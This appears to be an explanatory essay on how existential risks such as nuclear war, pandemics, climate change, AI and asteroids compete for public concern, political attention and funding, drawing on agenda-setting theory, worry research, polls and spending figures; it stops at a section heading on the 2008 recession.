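# How existential risks compete for political attention and funding

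## What do existential risks compete for, and why might one's gain be another's loss?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term prospects. People who study the subject usually list five sources. Nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people outright, and soot from burning cities could dim the sun enough to ruin harvests for years. An engineered pandemic would begin if a pathogen altered to spread faster or kill more often escaped from a laboratory or was used as a weapon. Climate change does its damage over decades, and those who fear extinction from it worry mainly about extreme warming and the famines and wars it might set off. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems more capable than people might escape human control, or a few people might use them to do enormous harm. AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent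 severe harm from advanced AI. Natural hazards, chiefly asteroid impacts and supervolcano eruptions, are much older than humanity and probably the least likely of the five to end it this century.

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm on a worldwide scale, whether or not humanity would recover. A risk is existential only if the disaster would leave no survivors, or leave them unable to recover. A pandemic that killed one person in ten would be a global catastrophe, but the survivors would most likely still have working farms, libraries and governments. Philosophers and some donors care a great deal about this difference. Pollsters, legislators and newspaper editors mostly don't, and refer to "climate change" or "nuclear weapons" without specifying the worst case. Most evidence about competition between these risks therefore concerns the wider category of global catastrophic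 risks.

Campaigners on all five risks appeal to the same public, the same legislatures and some of the same foundations. When one campaign does well, the others may therefore lose something, but this overlap alone doesn't show what they would lose.

### Four things in short supply

Private worry is a feeling that a person can have without saying or doing anything about it. Attention is the time someone spends reading about a threat, or the space an editor gives it in the news. A place on the political agenda is a hearing, a vote or a passage in a president's speech. Money is a budget line or a grant. The word "salience" (how prominent an issue is in people's minds, in the news or in politics at a given time) covers several of these, so it helps to specify whose minds or which news each use refers to.

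Attention, legislative time, money and worry differ in how limited they are. Attention has a fixed limit because there are only so many hours in a day. A legislature can add committees but can't easily hold more floor votes. Funding can grow, since governments can borrow and newly rich donors can support one cause without taking money from another. It is unclear whether people's capacity for worry has a limit.

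Public concern, political attention and funding are also only loosely linked. Bevan and Jennings, in *Representation, Agendas and Institutions*, compared what the US and British publics named as the most important problem between 1951 and 2003 with what their governments talked about, legislated on and spent money on. Executive speeches followed the public's priorities most closely, while laws and budgets followed them less. They attributed the difference to friction, because a leader can quickly change the subject of a speech, but many people can slow down a law or a budget. So if a war pushes pandemics out of headlines and speeches, the pandemic budget may hardly change. A risk can also lose its funding while people remain worried about it.

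A large increase in funding for one risk can also give some funders a reason to support another. These funders favor neglected problems, meaning those that receive few resources, because they expect an additional dollar to do more good there.

### Crowding out, and how to put a number on it

Crowding out happens when a rise in attention, concern or money for one risk causes a fall for another. A rise in attention to AI alongside a fall in attention to climate change does not establish crowding out, because attention to climate change might have fallen anyway.

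The displacement rate expresses the size of the effect. If A is the risk that gains and B the one that may lose,

$$\text{displacement rate} = -\,\frac{\text{change in B that A's rise caused}}{\text{rise in A}}$$

A rate of 1 means the competition is fully zero-sum, so B loses one unit for every unit A gains. A rate of 0 means there is no competition, and a negative rate means both gain.

Suppose a newspaper runs 20 more stories a month about AI than it did last year, and 8 fewer about climate change. Last year there was a climate summit, and 5 of those 8 stories would have disappeared anyway. AI displaced the other 3, so the displacement rate is 3/20, or 0.15. Dividing all 8 by 20 would give 0.4, which is too high. In practice, nobody can observe how many stories would have disappeared anyway, but experiments, panel surveys and comparisons over time are ways of estimating that number.

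The displacement rate can differ by direction. For example, new stories about AI might displace some about climate change, while new stories about climate change displace none about AI. The rate also applies to only one pair of risks at a time. If the newspaper's size is fixed, the 20 new stories must replace 20 old ones, so the displacement rates across all other topics add up to 1. But the old stories could be almost entirely about sport and crime, in which case other existential risks would lose little or no coverage, even though the competition is zero-sum overall.

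Measuring coverage by share also causes confusion. Suppose the newspaper prints 1,000 stories a month, 40 of them (4%) on climate change. It then moves online and publishes 1,600 a month, still with 40 on climate change. The share has fallen by more than a third, to 2.5%, but readers can find as many climate stories as before, so the displacement rate counted in stories is zero.

An issue's share of coverage and its amount of coverage rise and fall together when the total space for news is fixed, as it was in the most important outlets in the early 1990s. Zhu (1992), in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, described a "news-pie": an American network newscast ran for about 22 minutes without commercials and fitted in 12 to 15 stories, and the front page of the *New York Times* carried seven or eight. Round-the-clock cable news was already adding to the total volume, but Zhu doubted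 that this made room for more issues rather than more material on the same ones, and was surer that it did not increase how much the audience could take in. This is the best argument for caring about shares even when volume grows, because if readers only take in the top of the page, a smaller share of the page can mean fewer readers. Counting stories can't settle the argument, though, because it depends on how readers behave.

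Some measures are zero-sum by design. When a poll asks for the single most important problem facing the country, one issue can gain share only if another loses it, even if people care about the other as much as before. Zhu knew of this objection and replied that people who were allowed to name as many issues as they liked still named at most four or five on average.

### Why attention moves on

The oldest of the standard theories is about boredom more than rivalry. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that American public attention to domestic problems goes through a regular "issue-attention cycle", largely regardless of how bad the problem is at the time. It has five stages:

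1. A bad condition exists and some experts are alarmed, but the public has not noticed. Objectively, things are usually worse at this point than they will be once people do notice.
2. Some dramatic event makes the problem famous. The alarm comes with a burst of confidence that the country can solve it soon.
3. People gradually realise what a solution would cost, and that part of the problem comes from arrangements that benefit a lot of them. (Downs's example was smog, and the cars that cause it.)
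4. Interest declines. Some people are discouraged, some feel threatened and push the thought away, and others just get bored.
5. The problem enters a long twilight, with occasional revivals.

Competition begins only in the fourth stage, when, as Downs observed, another issue is usually entering the second and attracts attention because it is new. The newcomer therefore speeds up a decline that was already under way. This makes crowding out hard to measure, because a risk in its fourth stage will seem to have been displaced by whatever issue happens to be rising that year. In the invented newspaper above, boredom could have had the same effect as the summit.

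Downs thought that only some problems go through the cycle. These tend to hurt a minority much more than the majority, to arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and to lack any excitement of their own (or to have lost it). Extinction would affect everyone, so extinction risk doesn't strictly meet the first condition. But Downs included that condition because most people don't feel the problem directly enough to stay interested, and this is especially true of extinction risk, which hardly anyone suffers from today. Climate change meets the second condition about as well as smog does. Nuclear weapons meet the third outside of crises, when the stockpile sits in its silos and generates very little excitement.

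The agencies and programmes that governments create while attention lasts nearly always survive its decline. Downs's example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, created as part of President Johnson's "War on Poverty" and still running in 1972, long after poverty had ceased to be a central public issue. Peters and Hogwood (1985) checked the cycle against the record of changes in the organisation of the US government and found that organisational activity in a policy area peaked either at the height of public concern or in the period right after. If that holds for existential risks too, a burst of attention matters mostly for what people build during it, and a later loss of attention does less damage than the news counts suggest.

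### Arenas with limited room

In *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems*, the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk (1988) treated public attention as a scarce resource that problems, and the people who promote them, compete for in public arenas such as the news media. Each arena has a "carrying capacity", a limit on how many problems it can deal with at a time. A problem has to beat others to enter an arena and must remain dramatic to stay there. But feedback between arenas makes a problem that succeeds in one more likely to succeed in others, so a problem that breaks through can grow very fast.

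In the summary by Geels and Penna (2015), a few problems reach "celebrity status", a larger number keep some public attention through the work of professionals and activists, and most remain marginal. This suggests that competition is stronger between some existential risks than others. Two risks competing for celebrity status may well take attention from each other, while an asteroid specialist with a small, steady following isn't obviously in anyone's way.

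Hilgartner and Bosk also thought that people attend first to problems that affect their own lives and have only "surplus compassion", which may be small, for other problems. Zhu inferred that people generally care less about international problems during an economic downturn. On this view, an existential risk competes mainly with personal concerns such as paying the rent, and less with other existential risks.

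Rogers, Dearing and Chang (1991), in *AIDS in the 1980s*, argued that the cycle and arena explanations are compatible, because the cycle describes how attention to an issue changes and competition between issues drives much of that change. This seems right, though Downs's bored and discouraged public would lose some interest in a problem even if no other came along.

### Zhu's test of the zero-sum theory

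Neither of these theories included a measurement of how much one issue takes from another. Jian-Hua Zhu, a communication researcher, tried to provide one.

Zhu described public life as a sequence of five agendas: what interest groups promote, what the media cover, what the audience cares about, what each policymaker would prioritize, and what the government as a whole decides on, which is clearest in its budget. Each agenda has limited room, generally less than the one before it. Zhu considered the audience's limit the most basic. People have only so many hours, and when they face too much information, they either shut some of it out or process all of it less well.

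Most research at the time took a single issue and asked whether more coverage led to more concern. Zhu objected that this ignores the rivals and so overstates the effect of coverage; in a preliminary test the overstatement came to between 30% and 78%. The replacement was a model in which people move between issues:

$$\Delta P_t = b\sum_i M_{t-1}\,Q_{i,t-1} \;-\; c\sum_i N_{i,t-1}\,P_{t-1}$$

$P$ is the percentage of the public that names the main issue as the country's most important problem, and $M$ is the amount of news about it. $Q_i$ is the percentage that names a rival issue $i$, and $N_i$ is the amount of news about that rival. The first term is recruitment, in which news about the main issue draws in people who currently worry about something else. The more of these people there are, the more it can draw in. The second term is defection, in which news about the rivals draws people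 away. The change in concern is recruitment minus defection.

The test used the three issues that Americans named most often between June 1990 and April 1991: the federal budget deficit, the Gulf conflict and the recession. Zhu counted stories on the front page of the *New York Times* and on the three networks' evening news over 48 weeks, and measured public concern using 16 national polls.

Between the deficit and the war, the theory worked. News about the deficit drew people who had been concerned about the war, mostly around the government shutdown of October 1990. War news drew people in the opposite direction after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August, and again when the allies built up their forces for the attack. The two coefficients were similar in size, at 0.53 and 0.47. (They are not displacement rates, since each multiplies a product of news and concern.)

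By contrast, news about the deficit or the war increased concern about the recession. Zhu attributed this to reporters on both stories, who kept speculating about what the deficit or the war would do to the economy. News about the recession appeared to draw people away from the other two issues, but neither effect was statistically significant.

Zhu concluded that competition is the norm because four of the six relationships pointed the predicted way. That is generous, since two of those four were not statistically significant. Of the four significant relationships, two pointed the predicted way and two the opposite way. Zhu also had only 16 polls to cover 48 weeks and filled the gaps by drawing straight lines between them, which makes the series look more informative than it is. The three issues made up only about 40% of the public's answers, yet the model has people moving only among those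 three. The model also treats one issue's gain as another's loss, so it can show which way people moved but is a weak test of whether the total was fixed. Zhu acknowledged the narrow choice of issues and the danger of inferring individual behaviour from national averages, since the polls could swing from deficit to war without any one person having swapped one concern for the other.

Later work has mostly supported Zhu's general rule. Peng and Zhu (2022) studied the US public agenda over some 60 years, allowing for cooperation and peaceful coexistence between issues as well as competition, and found that competition prevailed. Jang and Park, in *Redirecting the Focus of the Agenda*, found that issues displaced one another in South Korean news, blogs and tweets in the four months after the 2014 *Sewol* ferry disaster. But Zhu's own paper cites exceptions, including a study that found coverage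 of AIDS, cancer and sexually transmitted diseases was either independent or mutually reinforcing.

In the 1992 result, the recession gained from its rivals' coverage because reporters saw a connection between the issues. Some existential risks are connected too. Nuclear war and climate change are linked by the effect of smoke on the world's weather, and AI and engineered pandemics by the possibility that an AI system helps somebody design a pathogen. A story about one risk in such a pair is partly a story about the other. Where advocates deny any connection, one would expect the issues to behave more like the deficit and the war. The best-known example is the distraction claim, which holds that talk of AI causing human extinction draws attention away from harm AI does now.

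### What a government can handle at once

Printing more newspaper pages or hiring more government officials doesn't remove the bottleneck in political attention. In *The Politics of Attention*, political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner (2005) explain why. They start from the observation that information is rarely scarce in politics. Agencies, lobbyists, academics and journalists give policymakers more of it than they can attend to, much of it biased and some of it false. Jones and Baumgartner describe agenda setting as the process by which a political system decides which of these signals to act on. *The Power of Economic Interests*, a paper on the US Congress, adopts their premise, stating bluntly that an institution has very limited attention and a more or less infinite number of problems it could work on.

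Specialisation lets a legislature's committees work on nuclear weapons, disease and the climate in the same week, but the legislature can't decide on them all at once. Lewallen (2024), in *The influence of conflict on agenda setting in the US Congress*, describes the "serial shift" from handling many issues side by side to taking them up one after another, which an institution must make to reach any decision. One issue's gain is most plainly the others' loss at this stage, because the rest wait while Congress decides on one. Politicians may not mind this, as Zhu quotes political scientist Robert Eyestone's remark that they often prefer to deal with one problem at a time.

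Lewallen notes that policymakers schedule some issues to come up again at regular intervals, which guarantees those issues some attention eventually. Nuclear weapons have this advantage in any country that votes on a defence budget each year. Risks that aren't scheduled this way have to compete for a place on the agenda each time.

Jones and Baumgartner add that responses to information are disproportionate. A problem gets little attention for years while evidence accumulates, then a great deal all at once. They trace this to the limits of human thinking, which organisations inherit, and regard it as unavoidable. This produces punctuated equilibrium, in which, according to *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, the same institutions make a great many small adjustments and a significant number of radical departures. If policy on existential risks follows this pattern, the displacement rate won't be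 constant. It could be near zero in ordinary years, when specialists handle each risk out of public view, and jump in the few months when one risk dominates the attention of top officials.

### Does worry run out too?

Attention is limited almost by definition, but it is less clear that feelings are. Psychologists have three hypotheses about what happens to people's feelings about other threats when one threat becomes more prominent.

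The finite pool of worry is the hypothesis that people have a limited capacity to worry, so that more worry about one threat means less about others. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, trace it to psychologist Elke Weber's 1997 chapter *Perception and Expectation of Climate Change*, which dealt with how farmers see and respond to a changing climate. The usual reference is a later paper, *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006), in which Weber argued that worry drives what people do about a risk much more than statistics do, and that global warming fails to produce worry because it is slow and abstract. Weber warned that making warming scarier might backfire, because when worry about one risk goes up, concern about others goes down, "as if people had only so much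 capacity for worry". Weber credited this observation to a 1991 paper by Linville and Fischer.

The main evidence in the 2006 paper came from farmers in Argentina. In 2004, Hansen, Marx and Weber asked them to plan a season's crops and to rate, from 0 to 10, how much they worried about politics, the weather and climate, the cost of inputs, and crop prices. The farmers then faced the same decisions again, this time with a forecast of a bad La Niña season. They worried more about the climate and less about politics, although nothing political had changed. Within each round, farmers who worried more about politics also tended to worry less about the climate, with correlations of −0.50 and −0.47.

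The result is neat, but it is weak support for a general law. Weber's summary mentions no comparison group that rated its worries twice without a forecast, so political worry may have fallen partly because the farmers were answering the same question again. Weber also reports a fall only in political worry, though a limited pool of worry would lead us to expect some decline in worry about input costs and crop prices too. And the task covered only one set of decisions on one farm. A farmer who has just heard about La Niña may sensibly conclude that politics is no longer the main threat to the season, and that change of priorities doesn't require a fixed capacity for worry.

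Weber's other example was the aftermath of the attacks of 11 September 2001, when Americans' concern about terrorism rose and their concern about the environment and civil liberties seemed to fall. The main practical advice from the hypothesis is still that scientists and policymakers should consider all the risks they want the public to keep in mind before they draw more attention to any one of them.

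The finite pool of attention is a weaker claim than the finite pool of worry. It holds that attention to one threat reduces attention to others, whether or not worry changes. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) states both claims. They are worth distinguishing because someone who reads only about a war for a month has less time for climate change but may fear it just as much as before.

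Affect generalisation is the hypothesis, from psychologists Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky, that fear of one threat spreads and raises concern about others. Their full paper appeared in 1983, but a short early report, Tversky and Johnson (1981), in *Affect and the Perception of Risk*, describes the core of the experiment. Participants read a graphic newspaper-style account of one person's death, on the pretext that the study was about newspaper reporting. The story contained almost no information about how common such deaths were, but it left readers much more depressed than a control group. Later, in a seemingly unrelated questionnaire, they estimated how many people die of various causes.

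Tversky and Johnson considered several ways readers might respond to a story about leukaemia. The rational response was to change nothing, since the story carried no information about frequencies. Readers might instead raise their estimate for leukaemia alone ("local" generalisation), for leukaemia and similar diseases but not plane crashes (a "gradient"), or for everything ("global" generalisation). In the first two studies, readers' estimates for all the causes of death were about 40% higher than the control group's, no matter how closely a cause resembled the story. In a third study, estimates for things like divorce and bankruptcy rose too. Some participants in that study read a sad story with no death or danger in it, and the effect was almost identical. The readers' mood seemed to raise their estimates, and the subject of the story hardly mattered.

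If the same held for existential risks, a frightening film about nuclear war would make people more afraid of pandemics, and of asteroids just as much. It may not hold, though, because the participants estimated how common various misfortunes are, which is different from worrying about them and further still from wanting a government to act. They also made their estimates just after a story had lowered their mood, whereas political campaigns run for years.

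For a threat A that becomes more prominent and another threat B, the predictions are:

| Hypothesis | Worry about B | Attention to B | Displacement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite pool of worry | Falls | No prediction | Above 0 for worry |
| Finite pool of attention | No prediction | Falls | Above 0 for attention |
| Affect generalisation | Rises | No prediction | Below 0 for worry |

Only the first and last rows contradict each other, and only when applied to the same people at the same time. A finite pool of attention is compatible with either. A new threat could make people more anxious about everything while they read only about that threat. A survey of worry would then suggest no crowding out, while a count of news stories would suggest the opposite. Later tests of the worry hypotheses have given mixed results, partly because some researchers measured worry and others measured attention.

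## How much public concern and money does each risk receive?

British adults name climate change more often than any other threat when asked what could cause human extinction. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises charitable funders, asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain between 31 July and 2 August 2024 to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, without giving them a list to choose from. Of the respondents, 58% named climate change, 42% named nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, 37% named pandemics, and 25% named cosmic events such as asteroid strikes and solar flares. Only 9% named AI, about as many as named earthquakes, storms and other natural disasters (10%).

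Either war or climate change can rank first in this survey, depending on how the answers are grouped. A language model sorted the answers, and the researchers checked the results by hand. They put "war" and "nuclear war" in separate categories. When these are combined, 75% of respondents mentioned war or weapons, ahead of the 65% who mentioned climate change, pollution or the environment in general. The 37% figure for pandemics is a poor guide to how many people fear an engineered pandemic, because it includes anyone who wrote just "diseases", while answers about man-made outbreaks had their own category.

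### Open questions, fixed lists and "top three" questions

In 2023 the polling company YouGov showed British people a list of possible causes of human extinction, rather than asking them to name causes unprompted, and let them choose up to three. Nuclear war came first with 55%, followed by climate change (38%), pandemics (29%), an asteroid (20%), and AI and the death of the world's bees (17% each).

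People pick AI from a list almost twice as often as they name it in answer to an open question, and the true gap is probably larger. Most of YouGov's respondents seem to have ticked two items, whereas nearly everyone in the 2024 survey filled in all three blanks. Fewer ticks should lower every percentage, which would explain much of the lower figure for climate change, but the figure for AI rose anyway. Rethink Priorities offers two guesses: people may not think of extinction by AI until somebody suggests it, and then find it plausible, or they may think of it but feel it would look silly to write down. Nuclear war also got a higher figure on the list, perhaps because people who would have written "war" ticked the closest option. The two polls were a year apart, so some of the difference could be a real change of opinion. But the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, also used an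 open question and got similarly low figures for AI, about 7% in the United States and 11% in the Netherlands.

A limit of three answers can also make risks appear to compete for concern when they don't. In the 2024 survey, voters for Reform UK, a right-wing party, tended to be the most likely to mention AI, although the party's manifesto had not raised it. They were also much less likely than other voters to mention climate change, which Rethink Priorities suggests may have left them with a spare answer. If so, concern about climate change would seem to crowd out concern about AI only because the form limited the number of answers.

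The researchers tried to correct for this by shuffling the answers 1,000 times, keeping each risk's popularity and each person's number of answers the same. They then checked which pairs of risks people named together more often or less often than in the shuffled versions. People who named nuclear weapons were somewhat more likely to name cosmic events as well. The researchers found little else they were confident in, and they warn that this kind of data has little power to detect such links.

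"Top three" questions about present-day concerns have the same limit, and they also include competing concerns that have nothing to do with extinction. Clean Energy Wire's *War, health and economic hardship top global concerns, climate slips* describes a 2025 survey the pollster Ipsos ran for the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber. Ipsos asked 40,000 people in 50 countries for their top three concerns. Wars and conflicts were chosen by 52% and climate change by 31%, which also ranked it below disease and economic hardship. In the countries Ipsos also polled in 2022, the gap between climate change and the leading concern grew from 12 to 16 percentage points. Concern about climate change fell by between 6.5 and 10 points in France, Denmark, the UK, Spain and Germany, and rose in Japan and Brazil.

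The European change may be a fall in public concern, as the council describes it, but a top-three question can't establish that any better than a "most important problem" poll can. A war in the region may have taken the climate's place on the list without people worrying any less about the climate. The 52% also doesn't measure concern about nuclear war, since most wars involve no nuclear threat.

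Pollsters can avoid the limit by having people rate each threat separately. *Climate Change, Conflict, and Poverty Emerge*, published in April 2026 by the polling and consulting firm GlobeScan, reports the results of using both methods in 33 markets. People were asked how serious each of a number of global problems was, and then which were most important to address. War and conflict, climate change and extreme poverty came top on both questions. War tended to lead in Europe, climate change in parts of Asia-Pacific, and poverty in North America and much of Africa, Latin America and the Middle East. Public health risks did well on seriousness but worse on priority. The public plausibly regards pandemics the same way when there isn't one, as a serious problem but not one of the first to address.

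Another advantage of ratings is that they can all rise or fall together. Pew Research Center asks Americans whether each item on a list is a major threat to the country, and it found that the share saying yes had fallen since 2022 for most items. For infectious disease, the share fell 7 points from 2022, when much of the public still regarded COVID-19 as an emergency.

### Where AI stands in the polls of 2026

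AI has climbed a long way in American polls since the British survey. Each year, Chapman University in California asks Americans how afraid they are of each item on a long list. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports the October results, from data collected in the spring. Fear of AI harming the political process ranked third, behind corrupt officials and another world war, and fear of AI hurting the economy ranked seventh. AI had never reached the top ten before. Tangermann (2026), in *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI*, noted that both fears ranked above the fear of a loved one dying or becoming seriously ill.

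Whether Americans now fear AI more than climate change depends on which of the survey's AI questions you compare. Marketplace reports that they do, but fear of AI replacing people at work and fear of AI harming personal relationships both ranked just behind climate change and the possibility of Iran using nuclear weapons. None of the AI fears in these reports is a fear of extinction.

Ranks also make small differences look big. *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025) gives percentages for 2025, and only 5.5 points separated third place from tenth. It found that 55.3% of Americans were afraid or very afraid of another world war, and 53.7% of Russia using nuclear weapons. The figures were 52.3% for biological warfare, 49.2% for AI replacing workers and 41.5% for climate change affecting the respondent's own area. If the 2026 percentages are as close together, a modest change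 in opinion could move an item a dozen places. The only entry under "artificial intelligence" in the 2025 list is about jobs. If the AI questions about politics and the economy were new in 2026, AI entered the top ten partly because Chapman asked about it in new ways.

Questions about AI and extinction itself produce almost any number one likes. Three American polls from 2026 got 27%, about two-thirds, and 73%:

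- In late May and early June, 27% of registered voters said that human extinction because of AI was *likely*, according to Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*.
- In September, a *Politico* poll that Tangermann cites found about two-thirds of Americans seeing at least a *moderate chance* that advanced AI could destroy humanity.
- At the end of September, 73% were *concerned* about AI as a potential threat to human survival, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

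Opinion may have shifted a bit over the summer, but most of this spread surely comes from the wording. People can be concerned about something they consider unlikely, which is why they buy house insurance.

Polls that repeat the same question are a better guide to change. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. The 9% from Britain in 2024 may well be out of date too, though the American figures don't show by how much.

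Concern that AI could end humanity still doesn't make it a political priority. In the poll that Jain discusses, which covered 3,008 registered voters, only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and left AI off. "Don't care" is too strong a description of these people, because they had only two places to fill, and groceries and healthcare are strong competition. The figures also imply something odd about the 6%. If 27% expect extinction and 25% expect it without prioritising AI, only about 2% do both. So roughly two-thirds of the voters who *do* prioritise AI don't think extinction likely, and presumably care about jobs or something else. (With numbers this small, rounding could change that fraction quite a lot.)

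Ipsos (2026) published a survey of 30 countries in November that asked about AI alongside more familiar security threats. It found that 77% of respondents saw disinformation as a real threat, 76% worried about hacking, and 66% believed an AI-based defence system could become a threat to humanity. Fear of such a system escaping human control was among the fastest-growing fears Ipsos measured. Sixty-four percent expected another major conflict involving global powers within 25 years.

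Nuclear concern has been much steadier. In AP-NORC's *AP NORC February 2026 W2 Topline* (2026), 52% of Americans chose one of the two highest levels of concern about Russia's nuclear programme, 51% about North Korea's and 49% about China's. The North Korean figure has stayed between 45% and 54% since 2019. According to Yeni Şafak's *Nearly half of Americans fear nuclear war within next decade* (2025), 46% of Americans told YouGov that a nuclear war involving their country was likely within ten years. That is well above the 27% who expect extinction by AI, but a nuclear war need not kill everyone, so the two figures don't show which risk people think is more likely to end humanity.

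The table lists the main figures by risk. Rows can safely be compared only if they come from the same survey question. The five British rows share one question, the two rows from the 50-country survey share another, and the two from Chapman University share a third.

| Risk | Level of concern | Place and year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% name it as a likely cause of extinction | Britain, 2024 | Rethink Priorities |
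| Climate change | 31% put it in their top three concerns | 50 countries, 2025 | Clean Energy Wire |
| Climate change | 41.5% fear its effects where they live | US, 2025 | Chapman University |
| Nuclear war | 42% name nuclear or similar weapons as a likely cause of extinction | Britain, 2024 | Rethink Priorities |
| Nuclear war | 46% think one involving the US likely within ten years | US, 2025 | Yeni Şafak |
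| Nuclear war | 52% very concerned about Russia's nuclear programme | US, 2026 | AP-NORC |
| War of any kind | 52% put it in their top three concerns | 50 countries, 2025 | Clean Energy Wire |
| Pandemics | 37% name them as a likely cause of extinction | Britain, 2024 | Rethink Priorities |
| Biological warfare | 52.3% fear it | US, 2025 | Chapman University |
| AI | 9% name it as a likely cause of extinction | Britain, 2024 | Rethink Priorities |
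| AI | 27% think extinction because of it likely | US, 2026 | Jain |
| AI | 73% concerned about it as a threat to human survival | US, 2026 | Quinnipiac University |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 25% name them as a likely cause of extinction | Britain, 2024 | Rethink Priorities |

### What philanthropists give

Private donors rank the risks quite differently. The most useful comparison comes from Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025). Coefficient Giving, known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy, is one of the largest funders of AI safety. It put philanthropic spending on climate mitigation at about $9-15 billion in 2023, and estimated that this was some 20 times as much as philanthropy for AI safety and security in 2024. Dividing by 20 gives the AI total that this implies:

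$$\frac{\$9\text{ billion}}{20} = \$450\text{ million} \qquad \frac{\$15\text{ billion}}{20} = \$750\text{ million}$$

The width of that range reflects uncertainty about climate giving and doesn't account for uncertainty about AI funding. The two figures are also from different years, and AI funding has probably grown since, because Coefficient Giving says it scaled up its technical safety funding in 2025. Coefficient Giving was also trying to recruit new donors, so it had a reason to choose a comparison that makes AI look underfunded. Still, even if a ratio of 20 were three times too high, climate would receive almost seven times as much as AI.

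"AI safety and security" is also a broad label. The grants Coefficient Giving describes include research on keeping control of AI systems that try to subvert their safeguards, but also tests of hacking ability, a database of semiconductor supply chains and online courses. A donor who cares only about extinction might count much less than $450 million.

Nuclear security receives much less. According to Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk*, a guide for donors from about 2023, philanthropists worldwide gave the field about $30 million a year after the MacArthur Foundation, a large funder, decided to leave it. On these figures, AI safety received 15 to 25 times as much philanthropic money as nuclear security, and climate mitigation received 300 to 500 times as much.

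Even less philanthropic money goes to backchannel diplomacy, in which current, former and likely future officials of rival powers meet confidentially. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Program* puts the total for work involving the United States at $1 million to $4 million a year. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, is one of the largest funders of these meetings and asks readers to donate to more of them, so it too has an interest in the number looking small.

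For biosecurity, the same organisation says only that philanthropy aimed at catastrophic risks is "in the tens to low hundreds of millions annually". The estimate is understandably vague, because there is no obvious way to decide which grants count. If it included every grant for vaccine development, disease surveillance and research into how pathogens cause illness, the total would be nearer $1 billion a year, most of it from a few big health foundations such as the Wellcome Trust and the Gates Foundation. Much of that money would help in an engineered pandemic, even though the donors had malaria or flu in mind.

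| Area | Philanthropy per year | Year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate mitigation | $9-15 billion | 2023 | Coefficient Giving |
| AI safety and security | $450-750 million (implied) | 2024 | Coefficient Giving |
| Catastrophic biosecurity | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Late 2025 or 2026 | Founders Pledge |
| Nuclear security | About $30 million | About 2023 | Founders Pledge |
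| Backchannel diplomacy involving the US | $1-4 million | Late 2025 or 2026 | Founders Pledge |

Adding up the rows would count some money twice. Coefficient Giving's AI grants include funding for tests of whether AI models could help somebody make a biological weapon, which a biosecurity funder might reasonably count as biosecurity spending. Founders Pledge puts both backchannel diplomacy and work on military AI under nuclear risk and great-power conflict.

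Philanthropic funding differs widely from public concern. In the British survey, more than four times as many people named nuclear weapons as named AI, yet AI risk receives at least 15 times as much philanthropic money as nuclear risk. Most of the donors are outside Britain, but no poll in the table above shows public concern favouring AI by anything close to that margin. The gap more likely arises because a few very rich people and foundations supply most of the money, and their priorities can differ from the public's. Coefficient Giving says that it and its main partner, the foundation Good Ventures, account for a "concentrated share" of giving to AI safety. With so few donors, a change in one donor's priorities can alter a risk's total funding more than years of change in public opinion.

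### What governments spend

Government budgets are much bigger and even harder to compare, because hardly any of them has a line for existential or global catastrophic risk.

US federal agencies spent roughly $24 billion on biosecurity in 2023, counting health, foreign aid and defence programmes. Most of this would be worth spending even if engineered pandemics were impossible, since ordinary outbreaks happen all the time. Budget requests can also mislead, because Congress may not approve them and they can cover several years. In 2022 the Biden administration requested $88.2 billion for pandemic preparedness over five years. If governments worldwide spend about $100 billion a year on biosecurity, which is a very rough guess and may be too high, the American share is about a quarter. Mistaking the request for a single year's spending would put that share at nearly 90%.

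Congress gave the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that maintains American warheads, about $2.6 billion for non-proliferation for 2024, over 80 times what philanthropists worldwide were giving to reduce nuclear risk. The money pays for securing uranium and plutonium, catching smugglers and preparing for nuclear terrorism. The agency received around $19 billion more that year for the warheads themselves. People who believe that deterrence prevents nuclear war would count some of this as spending on safety too, while a disarmament campaigner would say that it adds to the danger.

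Spending on planetary defence, the search for dangerous asteroids and ways to deflect them, is easier to count because almost nobody does this work for any reason other than preventing impacts. NASA's programme received between $100 million and $300 million a year in the mid-2020s, much of it for one space telescope, NEO Surveyor.

Climate change receives far more money than asteroid defence. The sponsors of the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 valued its energy and climate measures at about $370 billion over ten years. Much of that consisted of tax credits, whose total cost depends on how much companies and households claim, and in 2025 Congress voted to end many of them early. The credits were also industrial policy, subsidising factories and power stations that have commercial value of their own, so the average of $37 billion a year is not directly comparable with NASA's asteroid budget.

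Government AI safety institutes, which test advanced models for dangerous abilities, started with far smaller sums. Britain announced an initial £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became its institute, and Congress provided up to $10 million for the American one in 2024. Both figures are from the institutes' early days and exclude safety research funded by other public bodies and AI companies' spending on making their own products safe. Even so, AI stands out among the five risks for its private funding. Donors worldwide gave at least 45 times as much for AI safety in 2024 as Congress gave the American institute, whereas most of the money for reducing the risks from nuclear weapons, pandemics and asteroids is public.

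## Does worry about one threat reduce worry about another?

Since Weber's study of Argentine farmers, researchers have tested the finite pool of worry on crises that hit whole countries: the 2008 recession, the COVID-19 pandemic and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Nearly all of these studies test whether the crisis made people less worried about climate change. Pollsters had been asking about climate change for years before each crisis, which gave researchers a baseline. Few studies have tested whether worry about other existential risks falls in the same way.

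### The recession of 2008

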